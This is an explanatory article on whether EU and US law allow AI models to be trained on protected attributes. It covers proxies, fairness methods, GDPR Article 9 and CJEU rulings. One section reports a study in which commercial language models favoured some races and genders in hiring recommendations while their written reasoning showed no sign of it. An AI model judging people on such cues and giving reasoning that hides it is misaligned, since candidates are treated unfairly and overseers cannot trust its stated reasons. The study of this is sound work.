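# Does the law forbid AI models to learn from race, sex and other protected attributes? Data protection and anti-discrimination rules applied to training data

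## Protected attributes, model training and the two bodies of law

In machine learning, software finds patterns in records of past cases and produces a model that predicts something about new ones. Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a policy or a benefit. The European Union and the United States both restrict the role that race, sex, religion or age may play in these decisions. These are protected attributes, personal characteristics on which anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Most of the rules date from before machine learning was common. Their drafters had in mind a manager who turns someone away, or an office that keeps files on people, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules apply to building a model.

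### From past loans to new applicants

Take a lender that wants to predict who will repay. It has records of 50,000 old loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when it paid out the money (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and what happened afterwards, repayment or default. In the simplest case the lender's developers choose a model that is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × years in job + …

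The weights are the model's parameters. During training, software fits them to past data. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting predictions with what borrowers actually did, and adjusts the weights to make the errors as small as it can. Large modern models have billions of parameters instead of a handful, but they are trained on the same principle.

At prediction time, the lender applies the finished model to a particular person. The model's weights stay fixed, and it estimates the applicant's chance of default from the information on their form, say 5 percent. The lender still needs a rule that turns this estimate into a decision, such as refusing everyone above 10 percent.

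Much depends on which past outcome the developers choose to predict. If they had used the loan officers' approvals and refusals instead of repayments, the model would imitate the officers, including their prejudices. Something similar happened at St George's, a British medical school, in the 1980s. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) recounts how an employee wrote a program to sort applications by observing the human selectors' decisions over several years and adjusting the program until it matched them. He set by hand the kind of weights that software now fits automatically, and to get the match he gave negative weights to women and to "non-Caucasian" applicants. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the British enforcement body, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

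### Five ways an attribute can enter

A protected attribute can be an input when a model makes predictions, or it can be used only in training or only in testing. It can also be included by accident in a large data set or inferred from other data.

A protected attribute such as sex is an input at prediction time when the application form asks for it and the model gives it a weight. If the weight on being female is negative, a woman scores lower than a man with the same income, debts and job. The St George's program worked this way.

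Training-only use means that developers use the attribute to fit the model and withhold it at prediction time. The technical literature calls such methods disparate learning processes. A lender might do this to narrow a gap between men and women, by telling the software to minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap between the average scores of men and women)

where λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap. The software needs the sex of every past borrower to compute the second term. The finished model has no field for sex at all.

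When the lender uses the attribute only for testing, it trains the model without the attribute and then uses it to check the results. If the model would approve 60 percent of the men in a test sample and 45 percent of the women, the lender has found a difference that it could not have measured without knowing each applicant's sex. The check itself does not change the model's weights, but if the lender refits the model because of what it found, the line between testing and training becomes hard to draw.

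Large datasets can include protected attributes by accident. Suppose the lender adds bank statements to its records because spending habits predict default. The statements also show a monthly gift to a mosque, a bill from a clinic and trade union dues, so the lender now holds information about religion, health and union membership that it never asked for. The larger the collection grows, the harder it is to be confident about what it contains.

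A protected attribute can be inferred from other data even when it is not recorded. A proxy is a permitted variable, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. Where people of different ethnic origin live in different districts, postcodes partly indicate ethnicity. Combinations of variables can also act as proxies. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company whose data show payment trouble among people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. If 90 percent of that group have dark skin, and the company asks the group for a deposit of €1,000 while their neighbours pay €100, the higher deposit falls mostly on dark-skinned customers. The company may be unaware of this, or it may have chosen the proxy deliberately to hide intentional discrimination.

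Some companies infer a protected attribute explicitly. A lender can estimate each applicant's ethnicity from surname and address and record the estimate, which creates new data about that person. The American retailer Target did something similar when, according to press reports, it used shopping records to identify pregnant customers. But the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* points out that a company can also predict the outcome it cares about directly from innocuous data. For example, a model can predict default risk from postcode without estimating ethnicity, so a regulator would find no recorded estimate.

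Proxies are also why deleting a protected attribute from the data often achieves little. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls it naive to rely on fairness through unawareness, the practice of leaving protected attributes out of the data in the hope that the model will be fair.

### What each body of law regulates

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, identified non-discrimination law and data protection law as the most relevant legal tools against discrimination by AI. The two bodies of law apply to different acts.

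Data protection law governs the handling of personal data from collection to deletion. In the EU the main instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and its duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Article 9 sets stricter rules for some sensitive kinds of data, known as special category data, and prohibits processing them unless one of ten exceptions applies.

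The United States has no general federal data protection law, only statutes for particular sectors such as health. American interviewers who avoid asking candidates about religion do so because of employment law, not privacy law. Employment law forbids religious discrimination, so the federal agency that enforces it discourages the question.

Anti-discrimination law governs how organisations treat people in particular areas of life, such as work, credit and housing. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) defines direct discrimination as occurring where one person "is treated less favourably than another" on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful for an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. These laws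 describe things done to a candidate, a customer or a tenant. EU and US law also covers some neutral practices that disadvantage one group more than others, and a lender's use of postcodes could be one of them.

The lender can therefore break either body of law without breaking the other. If it records applicants' religion when no exception applies and never looks at the entry again, it breaches Article 9 but discriminates against nobody. A loan officer who turns women away on sight and writes nothing down is discriminating, but Article 9 does not apply to the refusal.

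### Which attributes, in which areas

Neither the EU nor the United States has a single list of protected attributes that applies in every context. The table shows how the GDPR, the EU equality directives and the main US federal statutes treat six common attributes. In the US columns, the employment statutes are Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act (FHA) covers the sale, rental, advertising and financing of homes.

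| Attribute | GDPR Article 9 | EU equality directives | US: work | US: credit (ECOA) | US: housing (FHA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Work, social protection, education, goods and services, housing | Yes (Title VII) | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Work, goods and services | Yes (Title VII) | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Work only | Yes (Title VII, since a 2020 ruling) | Not named; unsettled | Not named; unsettled |
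| Age | No | Work only | Yes, from 40 (ADEA) | Yes | No |
| Religion | Yes | Work only | Yes (Title VII) | Yes | Yes |
| Health or disability | Yes (health) | Work only (disability) | Yes (disability, ADA) | No | Yes (disability) |

A "no" means only that the law at the top of the column does not cover the attribute, and another law may. The ADA, for example, applies to public services and public accommodations as well as to employers. American states and European countries also often go further than the federal statutes and the directives.

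Article 9 of the GDPR does not list sex or age, so they count as ordinary personal data, even though they are among the oldest concerns of anti-discrimination law. A European lender can use data on sex under the GDPR's general rules to test whether its model disadvantages women, but it must find an exception to Article 9's prohibition before it can run the same test for ethnic origin. Conversely, Article 9 covers political opinions and trade union membership, which the equality directives do not list.

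The directives also protect some attributes in fewer areas of life than others. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) restates that the rules on racial or ethnic origin extend to education, healthcare, housing and services, while those on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation cover only employment and vocational training. Two further directives deal with sex, one for employment and one for goods and services. Because a loan is a service, a lender that refuses someone for being a woman or Roma breaches rules that derive from the directives, but one that refuses someone for being gay or 70 does not, unless national law fills the gap.

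The Commission proposed in 2008 to close this gap by extending protection on those four grounds to areas such as education, health, housing and services. The proposal needs the agreement of every member state in the Council, which has blocked it since. In July 2025 the Commission decided to keep the proposal alive, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission keeps ‘anti-discrimination’ directive on agenda*. It was still before the Council in November 2025, according to a progress report by the Council's presidency, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (Council of the European Union, 2025).

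The uncertain entries for the United States concern sexual orientation. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an employer who discriminates based on sexual orientation also discriminates based on sex, which Title VII forbids. That ruling was about employment and does not by itself settle what "sex" means in the credit and housing statutes.

### A forbidden decision and a model that learned

Suppose the lender used the sex of past borrowers only in training. Two applicants with the same income, debts, job and postcode get the same score, whatever their sex. On one view, that settles the question, because the lender has treated no applicant differently for being a man or a woman. On the opposing view, sex did help determine who received a loan, because without the sex column the model's weights would have been different and some applicants near the threshold would have got the opposite decision.

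The statutes do not expressly say whether a rule that forbids basing a decision on an attribute also forbids a model that learned from that attribute, and this question underlies the disagreement. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* likens the technical distinction between training and prediction to the legal distinction between an overall policy that takes a group's interests into account and a decision about an individual. But it warns that the technical distinction is "far from legally determinative" and that there is little case law on machine learning. In Europe, few complaints arise from which such case law could develop. Surveys cited by the European Commission estimate that between 5 and 11 percent of victims report discrimination of any kind.

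The answer also differs between the two bodies of law because training and prediction involve different people. Data protection law covers the use of past borrowers' records to train the model, even though those borrowers may never apply for a loan again. Anti-discrimination law protects the applicants, most of whom have no records in the training data. A lender could have every past borrower's explicit consent to the use of their ethnic origin, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9, and still face a discrimination claim from an applicant whom the model turned down.

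## What a model learns when the attribute is deleted, hidden or used

Developers often delete the protected attribute before training to keep a model from discriminating. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie surveyed the most common prediction tools in American criminal justice, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and found that all of them exclude race. But deleting an attribute also changes the weights on the remaining ones, and a small example shows by how much.

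### The postcode penalty

Suppose a lender has given each past borrower a score out of 100 for how well they repaid. Half of the borrowers live in postcode A and half in postcode B. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of the borrowers in postcode A and 20 percent in postcode B, and the rest belong to group 2. Everyone in group 1 scored 60 and everyone in group 2 scored 70, wherever they lived.

If the records include the group, the software finds a formula that fits them perfectly:

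score = 70 − 10 × (in group 1) + 0 × (in postcode A)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the borrower fits the description and 0 otherwise. Postcode gets no weight because it made no difference to repayment.

Without the group column, the software can only compare the postcodes. The average score is 62 in A (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70) and 68 in B, so the best formula is now:

score = 68 − 6 × (in postcode A)

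An applicant loses 6 points for living in postcode A. This is the 10-point gap between the groups multiplied by 0.6, the difference in group 1's share of the two postcodes (0.8 − 0.2).

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let β be the weight on postcode when the group is in the data, γ the weight on the group, and α the difference in group share between the postcodes. A model fitted without the group gives postcode a weight of β + γα, which here is 0 + (−10 × 0.6) = −6. Yang and Dobbie call γα a proxy effect. It is zero only if the group does not help to predict the outcome or if postcode does not correlate with the group. The formula holds whether or not any of the variables causes the outcome.

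Insurers have the same problem when they set prices. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu developed a way to split a price's sensitivity to a variable into the variable's direct effect on the prediction and its effect as a proxy for a protected attribute. In the postcode example, all 6 points would come from the proxy effect.

The lender could delete the postcode as well, but other columns would serve as proxies instead. Yang and Dobbie checked eleven inputs in data on New York City defendants, including age, current charge and past convictions. All eleven correlated with race, so excluding every correlated input would have left a model with nothing to learn from.

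### Fitting with the attribute and averaging it out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a remedy that keeps the correlated variables. The lender first fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the weight on postcode reflects only postcode's own predictive value. When making predictions, the lender replaces each applicant's value for the attribute with the population average. In the example, half of the population is in group 1, so everyone gets 70 − 10 × 0.5 = 65, with no penalty for postcode.

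| Applicant | Group used | Group deleted | Group averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, postcode A | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| Group 1, postcode B | 60 | 68 | 65 |
| Group 2, postcode A | 70 | 62 | 65 |
| Group 2, postcode B | 70 | 68 | 65 |
| Average gap between groups | 10 | 3.6 | 0 |

Deleting the group narrows the average gap from 10 points to 3.6, but it also moves part of the burden onto people in group 2 who live in A. Averaging removes the gap but makes the predictions less accurate. Each one is 5 points away from the past score, compared with an average of 3.2 points when the lender deletes the group.

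The calculation assumes that the effects add up, so that belonging to group 1 lowers the score by the same amount in both postcodes. If the gap were 15 points in A and 5 in B, a single weight for the group would be wrong in both. The method also does not correct the past scores. If loan officers had marked down everyone in postcode A out of prejudice, averaging out the group would not remove the penalty attached to the postcode itself.

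Averaging out race also does not equalise the groups' predicted risks when other inputs differ between them. Yang and Dobbie show this with an invented population of 100 defendants, in which 80 percent of the Black and 30 percent of the white defendants have a criminal record. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date when race is deleted from the data, and 54.1 when it is included. Averaging out race keeps the lower figure, but the average predicted risk is still 64 percent for Black defendants and 37 percent for white ones, because a record also predicts missed court dates within each race.

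Pope and Sydnor applied their method to data from an American system that profiles people claiming unemployment benefit. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a lender or agency would lose by banning the contentious variables outright.

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on 264,379 cases of Black and white men who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whom New York judges released before trial. They added a variant that fits the model to white defendants only and applies the weights to everyone. Users of this variant have to choose a baseline group, and they suggest the group whose records are least likely to have been distorted by discrimination. The table shows what would have happened if a court had released the half of these defendants with the lowest predicted risk of missing a court date.

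| Model | Share of released defendants who are Black | Share of released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Most of the change came from deleting race. Averaging it out added just under one percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this would have meant about 3,500 more Black defendants released across the city over the period and 76 more missed court dates. At a release rate of 70 percent instead of 50 percent, the model fitted to white defendants did slightly worse than the model with race deleted. The data leave out the men whom judges kept in jail, so nobody knows how well the models would have predicted their behaviour.

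A lender that uses this method must know which group its past borrowers belong to, though perhaps not for every borrower, and doesn't need this information for new applicants. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal for insurers to collect race from only some customers, by offering them a discount, and to use a neural network to determine from their data how to adjust the model for everyone.

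Guessing the group from the postcode is a poor substitute for knowing it. If the lender in the example treated everyone in A as group 1 and everyone in B as group 2, it would guess right for 80 percent of borrowers but measure a gap of 6 points instead of 10. It also could not separate the effect of the group from the effect of the postcode, because the two columns would be identical.

### Training for equal outcomes

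To define training-only use formally, let x be the permitted information about a person, y the outcome and z the protected attribute.

ordinary training: (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) → f(x)

training-only use: (x₁, y₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ, zₙ) → f(x)

In both cases the result is a function of x alone. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses this definition to examine how such methods affect individual applicants.

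Pope and Sydnor's method fits the definition because it enters the same average for everyone. Lipton and colleagues studied methods with a different goal, which is to bring the groups' outcomes closer together, for instance by adding a penalty during training for the gap between them. Such a penalty can make the model rely more heavily on proxies.

In the postcode example, suppose that income is also in the data and that it leaves group 1 an average of 6 points behind. The software can close this gap by giving postcode A a bonus of 10 points. Since 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2 live there, the bonus raises group 1's average by 8 points and group 2's by 2. But the fifth of group 1 that lives in B gets nothing, and the fifth of group 2 that lives in A gets 10 points it has no claim to.

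Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated hiring data on 2,000 candidates. In the simulation, past employers hired on work experience alone. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary model was 96 percent accurate and hired women at 26 percent of the rate for men. A method that used sex only during training made the rates nearly equal by favoring long hair, and accuracy fell to 74 percent. The resulting model rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted several long-haired men whom the ordinary model had rejected.

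Employers are unlikely to record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on real applications from about 9,000 students to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To imitate past prejudice, they changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections and trained models on the altered data. The remaining information, such as country of origin and research interests, was a weak guide to gender. A model trained to guess gender from it ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Even so, the training-only method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and 5 of those students were women whose other characteristics resembled those of the men.

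They recommend instead using the attribute openly at prediction time. An ordinary model estimates each applicant's chance of success, and the decision-maker sets a separate threshold for each group. They prove that no rule is more accurate for a given limit on the gap between the groups' admission rates, because once the number of admissions from each group is fixed, the most accurate choice is to admit the candidates with the highest estimated chance in each. A rule that does not use group membership will sometimes admit a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. The proof assumes that the estimates are correct, which is only approximately true with real data.

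On the admissions data, the training-only method raised women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 percent of men's but could not raise it higher. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to about 100 percent when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one further percentage point. Lipton and colleagues also compared the two approaches on five public data sets. On the credit card default data, the training-only method lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 percent and slightly worsened the ratio between the groups' rates, to 85 percent, while separate thresholds equalised the rates at the same 74 percent accuracy. On a marketing data set, both approaches equalised the rates.

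Separate thresholds openly treat people differently by group, and it is doubtful that American law allows them. Lipton and colleagues argue that using the attribute only in training may be no safer. If the permitted information x completely reveals the attribute z, so that z = g(x) for some function g, then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)). A flexible enough model that never receives the attribute can therefore do everything that a model with access to it could do. They also point out that developers who use such methods have a reason to add otherwise useless variables that predict the attribute, since these make it easier to close the gap.

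### Recovering sex from a trained network

Complete redundancy of that kind is rare in loan files but common in photographs. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) used a public collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "smiling", "attractive", "young" and "male". They trained neural networks to predict one label from each of 72 pairs, treating the other as the protected attribute. The training objective penalized the gap between the groups' average outputs, and they repeated the training with twelve penalty strengths.

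A neural network processes an image in several steps, or layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and it computes its answer from the last list. Lohaus and colleagues then kept each network fixed and trained a simple linear model to guess the protected attribute from that list. The guesses became more accurate as the penalty grew in 71 of the 72 pairs, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. If the penalty had removed information about the attribute, the guesses should have become less accurate. For networks that predicted "attractive", the accuracy of guessing who was male rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 percent.

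To equalise the results of two groups, a network has to raise one group's scores and lower the other's, and it can do this more precisely if its internal numbers distinguish the groups.

To find out whether the separation affected decisions, Lohaus and colleagues built a second kind of network that had one output for the task (f) and another for the protected attribute (g). They combined the outputs into a single score, f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂, and chose the constants a₁ and a₂ so that its decisions matched those of a network trained with the penalty. On the "attractive" task, the two agreed about as often as two copies of the penalised network trained from different random starting points. They then changed only g, giving each person the typical value of the other group, and counted how many decisions flipped. In the networks with the smallest gaps, up to 30 percent of decisions flipped, while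 retrained copies differed on about 7 percent.

Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks treat people differently by sex or race even though they receive neither as an input at prediction time, and that they are likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States. They limit the finding to some methods on some data. In smile recognition, the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, and too few decisions flipped to tell whether the network treated people differently. Retrained copies of a network also differ in their decisions, so the test cannot show that a particular person lost out because of sex. A face reveals sex far more reliably than the admissions files did, so a lender's model might have much less information about sex to use.

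### The case for leaving the attribute out

Some researchers defend fairness through unawareness. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) compared models with and without a protected attribute as an input, using American census data on income and employment, with more than a million records each, and Swiss data on about 69,000 unemployed people. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 percent, and sometimes raised it. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions typically shrank by 15 to 80 percent.

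Part of the explanation is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up weighted inputs, as in the lender's formula, then converts the sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. A fixed deduction for women that gives a woman 90 percent when an otherwise identical man gets 95 therefore gives a woman 50 percent when an otherwise identical man gets 68. If the approval threshold is just above 50 percent, a modest difference between men and women in the data produces a large difference in decisions.

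Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with a model that predicts from education and sex whether someone in New York earns at least $50,000. It gave a favourable prediction to men with an associate's degree, usually two years of college, but to women only if they had at least a master's degree. Removing sex as an input lowered accuracy from 70.0 to 69.9 percent. The share of favourable predictions fell from 48 to 39 percent for men and rose from 21 to 45 percent for women.

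Two equally accurate models can make very different decisions, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. Many people sit close to the threshold, where the data barely favour one prediction over the other, so a developer can change the predictions for many of them with little effect on total accuracy. If those people belong mostly to one group, the gap between the groups changes a great deal.

Höltgen and Oliver's practical case is an algorithm for the Austrian employment service, which political and legal disputes have kept out of use. It was meant to reserve costly training courses for job seekers with middling prospects. The model deducted points for being a woman and, for women only, further points for care duties. It put 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men in the group with prospects too poor for a course. Höltgen and Oliver imitated the scheme with the Swiss data. One type of model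 put 8.3 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men in that group when gender was an input, and 6.1 percent of women and 4.5 percent of men when it was not. Both versions ranked job seekers almost equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Lipton and colleagues, because a model trained purely for accuracy uses sex to reproduce past differences, while separate thresholds use it to offset them. Deleting race also achieved most of the improvement in the New York figures. Höltgen and Oliver's evidence supports deleting the attribute over using it as an ordinary input, but they did not test deletion against training-only use or separate thresholds. They also say that unawareness is not enough to make a model fair.

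### Names and other cues in language models

A language model that screens job applications reads the whole CV, so developers can't remove a protected attribute by deleting a column. A first name, a women's college or membership of a Black students' association can all indicate one.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how much such cues affect hiring recommendations. Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open models whether to interview candidates whose CVs signalled different races and genders. Earlier experiments had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. The instruction stopped working once they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10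 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups.

Where differences appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The St George's program did the reverse, but the rules on direct discrimination and disparate treatment protect men and white people too. The models also responded to cues as slight as the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign of this, so an employer who checked only that reasoning would have missed the bias.

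### Erasing an attribute takes labelled examples

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. Like the networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied, a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that signal a woman tend to lie further along some direction in this space than texts that signal a man. If v is that direction, with length 1, and h is the point for a particular CV, the correction is

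h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

where h · v measures how far along the direction the CV lies and c is a fixed value. After the correction every CV has the same position on that axis and keeps its position on all others. The step resembles Pope and Sydnor's, with the difference that it replaces an internal signal instead of an entry on a form. It brought the differences in interview rates down to under 1 percent in most tests and below 2.5 percent in all of them, and the models' other abilities remained largely intact.

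The employer can apply the formula to a new CV without knowing the candidate's sex, but finding v requires knowing which examples belong to which group. The simplest method is to take the difference between the average of the points for texts about women and the average for texts about men. Without labels, the employer cannot tell which of the thousands of possible directions stands for sex and which for seniority or for a career in nursing.

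The labels need not come from real people. Karvonen and Marks used a simple synthetic data set. This is possible with text because a researcher can write two versions that differ only in the name and knows what each name signals. A lender cannot do this as easily with bank records, because it would first need data from real customers of known ethnicity to learn how spending differs between ethnic groups.

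Other methods erase the protected attribute during training. In one family, a second part of the network is trained to predict the attribute from the internal numbers, and the software adjusts the rest of the network until those predictions fail. This only works if each training example is labelled with the attribute. Lohaus and colleagues expected such networks to avoid the problem they had found, at least in the last layer, but did not test them. They note that these methods usually lose more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap, and that the attribute might survive in earlier layers. Checking for this means training another model to predict the attribute, which also requires labelled examples.

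## Sensitive data under the GDPR and whether training counts as processing it

Most methods for reducing bias require data on which group each past borrower belongs to. If the attribute is ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing that data unless an exception applies. A European lender therefore needs to know whether training a model counts as processing, and which of the lender's data the article covers.

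### Why training is processing

Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 4(2) defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data". Its examples include collection, storage, retrieval, consultation, use and erasure.

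Suppose the lender adds a column for ethnic origin to its 50,000 old loan records and uses the column only in training. Each row relates to an identifiable borrower, so the records are personal data, and the new column reveals ethnic origin. The lender collects and stores the entries, and its software retrieves and uses them to compare the groups' average scores and adjust the model's weights. These steps are all processing, whether or not a decision follows or the finished model has a field for ethnicity. Without an exception, the lender therefore breaches Article 9 even if it never uses the model.

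The EU institutions also treat training as processing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft's explanatory text, reproduced in the working paper *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (Council of the EU, 2026), states that AI development relies on personal data during training, testing and validation.

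In *ND v DR* (2024), a case about online pharmacy orders that lawyers usually call Lindenapotheke, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the prohibition covers the processing of sensitive data "irrespective of its stated purpose". That leaves developers little room to argue that training is exempt because it looks for general patterns rather than information about individuals.

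Article 9 applies equally whether the lender uses ethnicity as an input at prediction time, only in training or only to test the results. The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data and erasing it. Comparing the approval rates of ethnic groups is therefore processing, because it requires consulting the ethnicity column, and so is deleting that column.

### A legal basis and an exception

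The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. To process any personal data, a controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. To process special category data, it also needs an exception under Article 9(2).

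Companies that train models often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. They must identify such an interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the interests of the people in the data do not outweigh it. The lawyers Kaufmann and Eisenmenger (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Package*, note that supervisory authorities accept AI development as a legitimate interest, but that companies often struggle with the rest of the test. The Commission's proposal would write the authorities' view into the GDPR but leave the balancing to be done case by case.

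Article 9(2) does not list legitimate interests among its exceptions. A lender whose business interest justifies training on income and debts therefore cannot rely on that interest to train on ethnic origin or health.

### Consent from past borrowers

The most obvious exception is explicit consent to the processing for one or more specified purposes. The CJEU requires the controller to present those purposes accurately, fully and in terms that are easy to understand. If a borrower let the lender use health information to arrange insurance, that consent does not extend to training a credit model.

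The lender would have to trace its past borrowers and ask each for consent. If 15,000 of the 50,000 agreed, the lender could train on their records, but they might differ from those who refused or never answered, so a gap between ethnic groups in this sample might be larger or smaller than the gap among all borrowers. People may also withdraw consent at any time. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger observe that companies often regard explicit consent as the only reliable exception, although it is difficult and often impossible to obtain.

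Consent must also be freely given. The American proposal that The Markup described, in which insurers would offer a discount to customers who disclose their race, would face this objection in Europe. The larger the discount, the harder it is to argue that customers had a free choice. National law can also rule out consent as an exception.

### Public data, public interest and research

A controller may process sensitive data that the person has manifestly made public, such as a politician's party membership or a statement of faith on a public profile. The person must have published the information themselves, so a newspaper article or a friend's post about them does not meet the condition. It is doubtful whether the exception covers what a developer deduces, because someone who publishes their name and photograph has not obviously chosen to publish their ethnic origin. The exception is of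 little use to the lender, because its borrowers disclosed their circumstances to the lender and not to the public.

The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim and include specific safeguards for the people concerned. A lender therefore can't invoke the public interest on its own authority. The EU AI Act provides such a basis for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions, but not for using ethnicity to make a credit model more accurate.

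Research also needs a basis in EU or national law, together with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A university that studies discrimination in lending may qualify. It is less clear when a company's product development counts as research, and the reform has reopened the issue. The Commission proposed a definition of scientific research, but the Council's first compromise removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

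The compromise text in the Council of the EU working paper requires research to have objective characteristics, such as a recognised method and ethical standards, and the controller's own description is not enough. In the same paper, Romania asked the Council to count product development by small and medium-sized companies as research, while France wanted research to be independent and free from undue pressure. Even under Romania's wording, a bank that trains a model to decide on loans would have difficulty presenting the work as research.

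The research exception also covers statistics, but it may not cover training a credit model, even though fitting a model is a statistical exercise. Recital 162 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes statistical purposes as ones whose results are not used to support decisions about particular people, and lenders use credit models to support such decisions.

Other exceptions cover particular fields. One permits processing necessary for health care, and Kaufmann and Eisenmenger report that some supervisory authorities accept it for certain uses of AI. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for AI development, but its explanatory text limits this to sensitive data that remain in a data set even though the developer does not need them. A developer who wants to train on ethnicity would still need one of the existing exceptions.

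### A partner's name and a pharmacy order

A column labelled "ethnic origin" clearly falls under Article 9. Other data are harder to classify because they may reveal a special category only by inference. The CJEU has interpreted "special categories" broadly in two judgments.

The first, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), is usually called OT after the initials used for the claimant. Lithuanian law required people in certain public positions to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse, cohabitee or partner, and provided for many of these declarations to be published online. OT headed a publicly funded environmental organisation and had not filed a declaration. A Vilnius court asked whether publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data if readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

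The wording of Article 9 gave some support to a narrower answer. The article uses "revealing" for some kinds of sensitive data, which fits information that emerges indirectly, but "concerning" for health and sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link. The CJEU declined to protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others on this basis. It noted that the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and reasoned that excluding indirect disclosures would make the protection less effective. It concluded that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special category data.

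In Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacist used Amazon to sell pharmacy-only medicines that do not require a prescription. A competitor sued to stop the sales until customers could consent in advance to the use of their health data. Customers had entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the products. The German court that referred the case doubted whether this information was health data, since people also buy medicines for others.

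In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU held that a customer's order for medicine is health data, because it links the medicine, and so the conditions it treats, to an identifiable person. Data qualifies if someone can learn about a person's health from it through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". The medicine need only be intended for the customer with "a certain degree of probability", and if it is for someone else, the order may reveal that person's health instead. The court disagreed with the Advocate General who advised it, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

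The judges added, repeating a point from a 2023 case against Meta, that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the controller does not want to obtain it. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, controllers now need both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 to process any data that may indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

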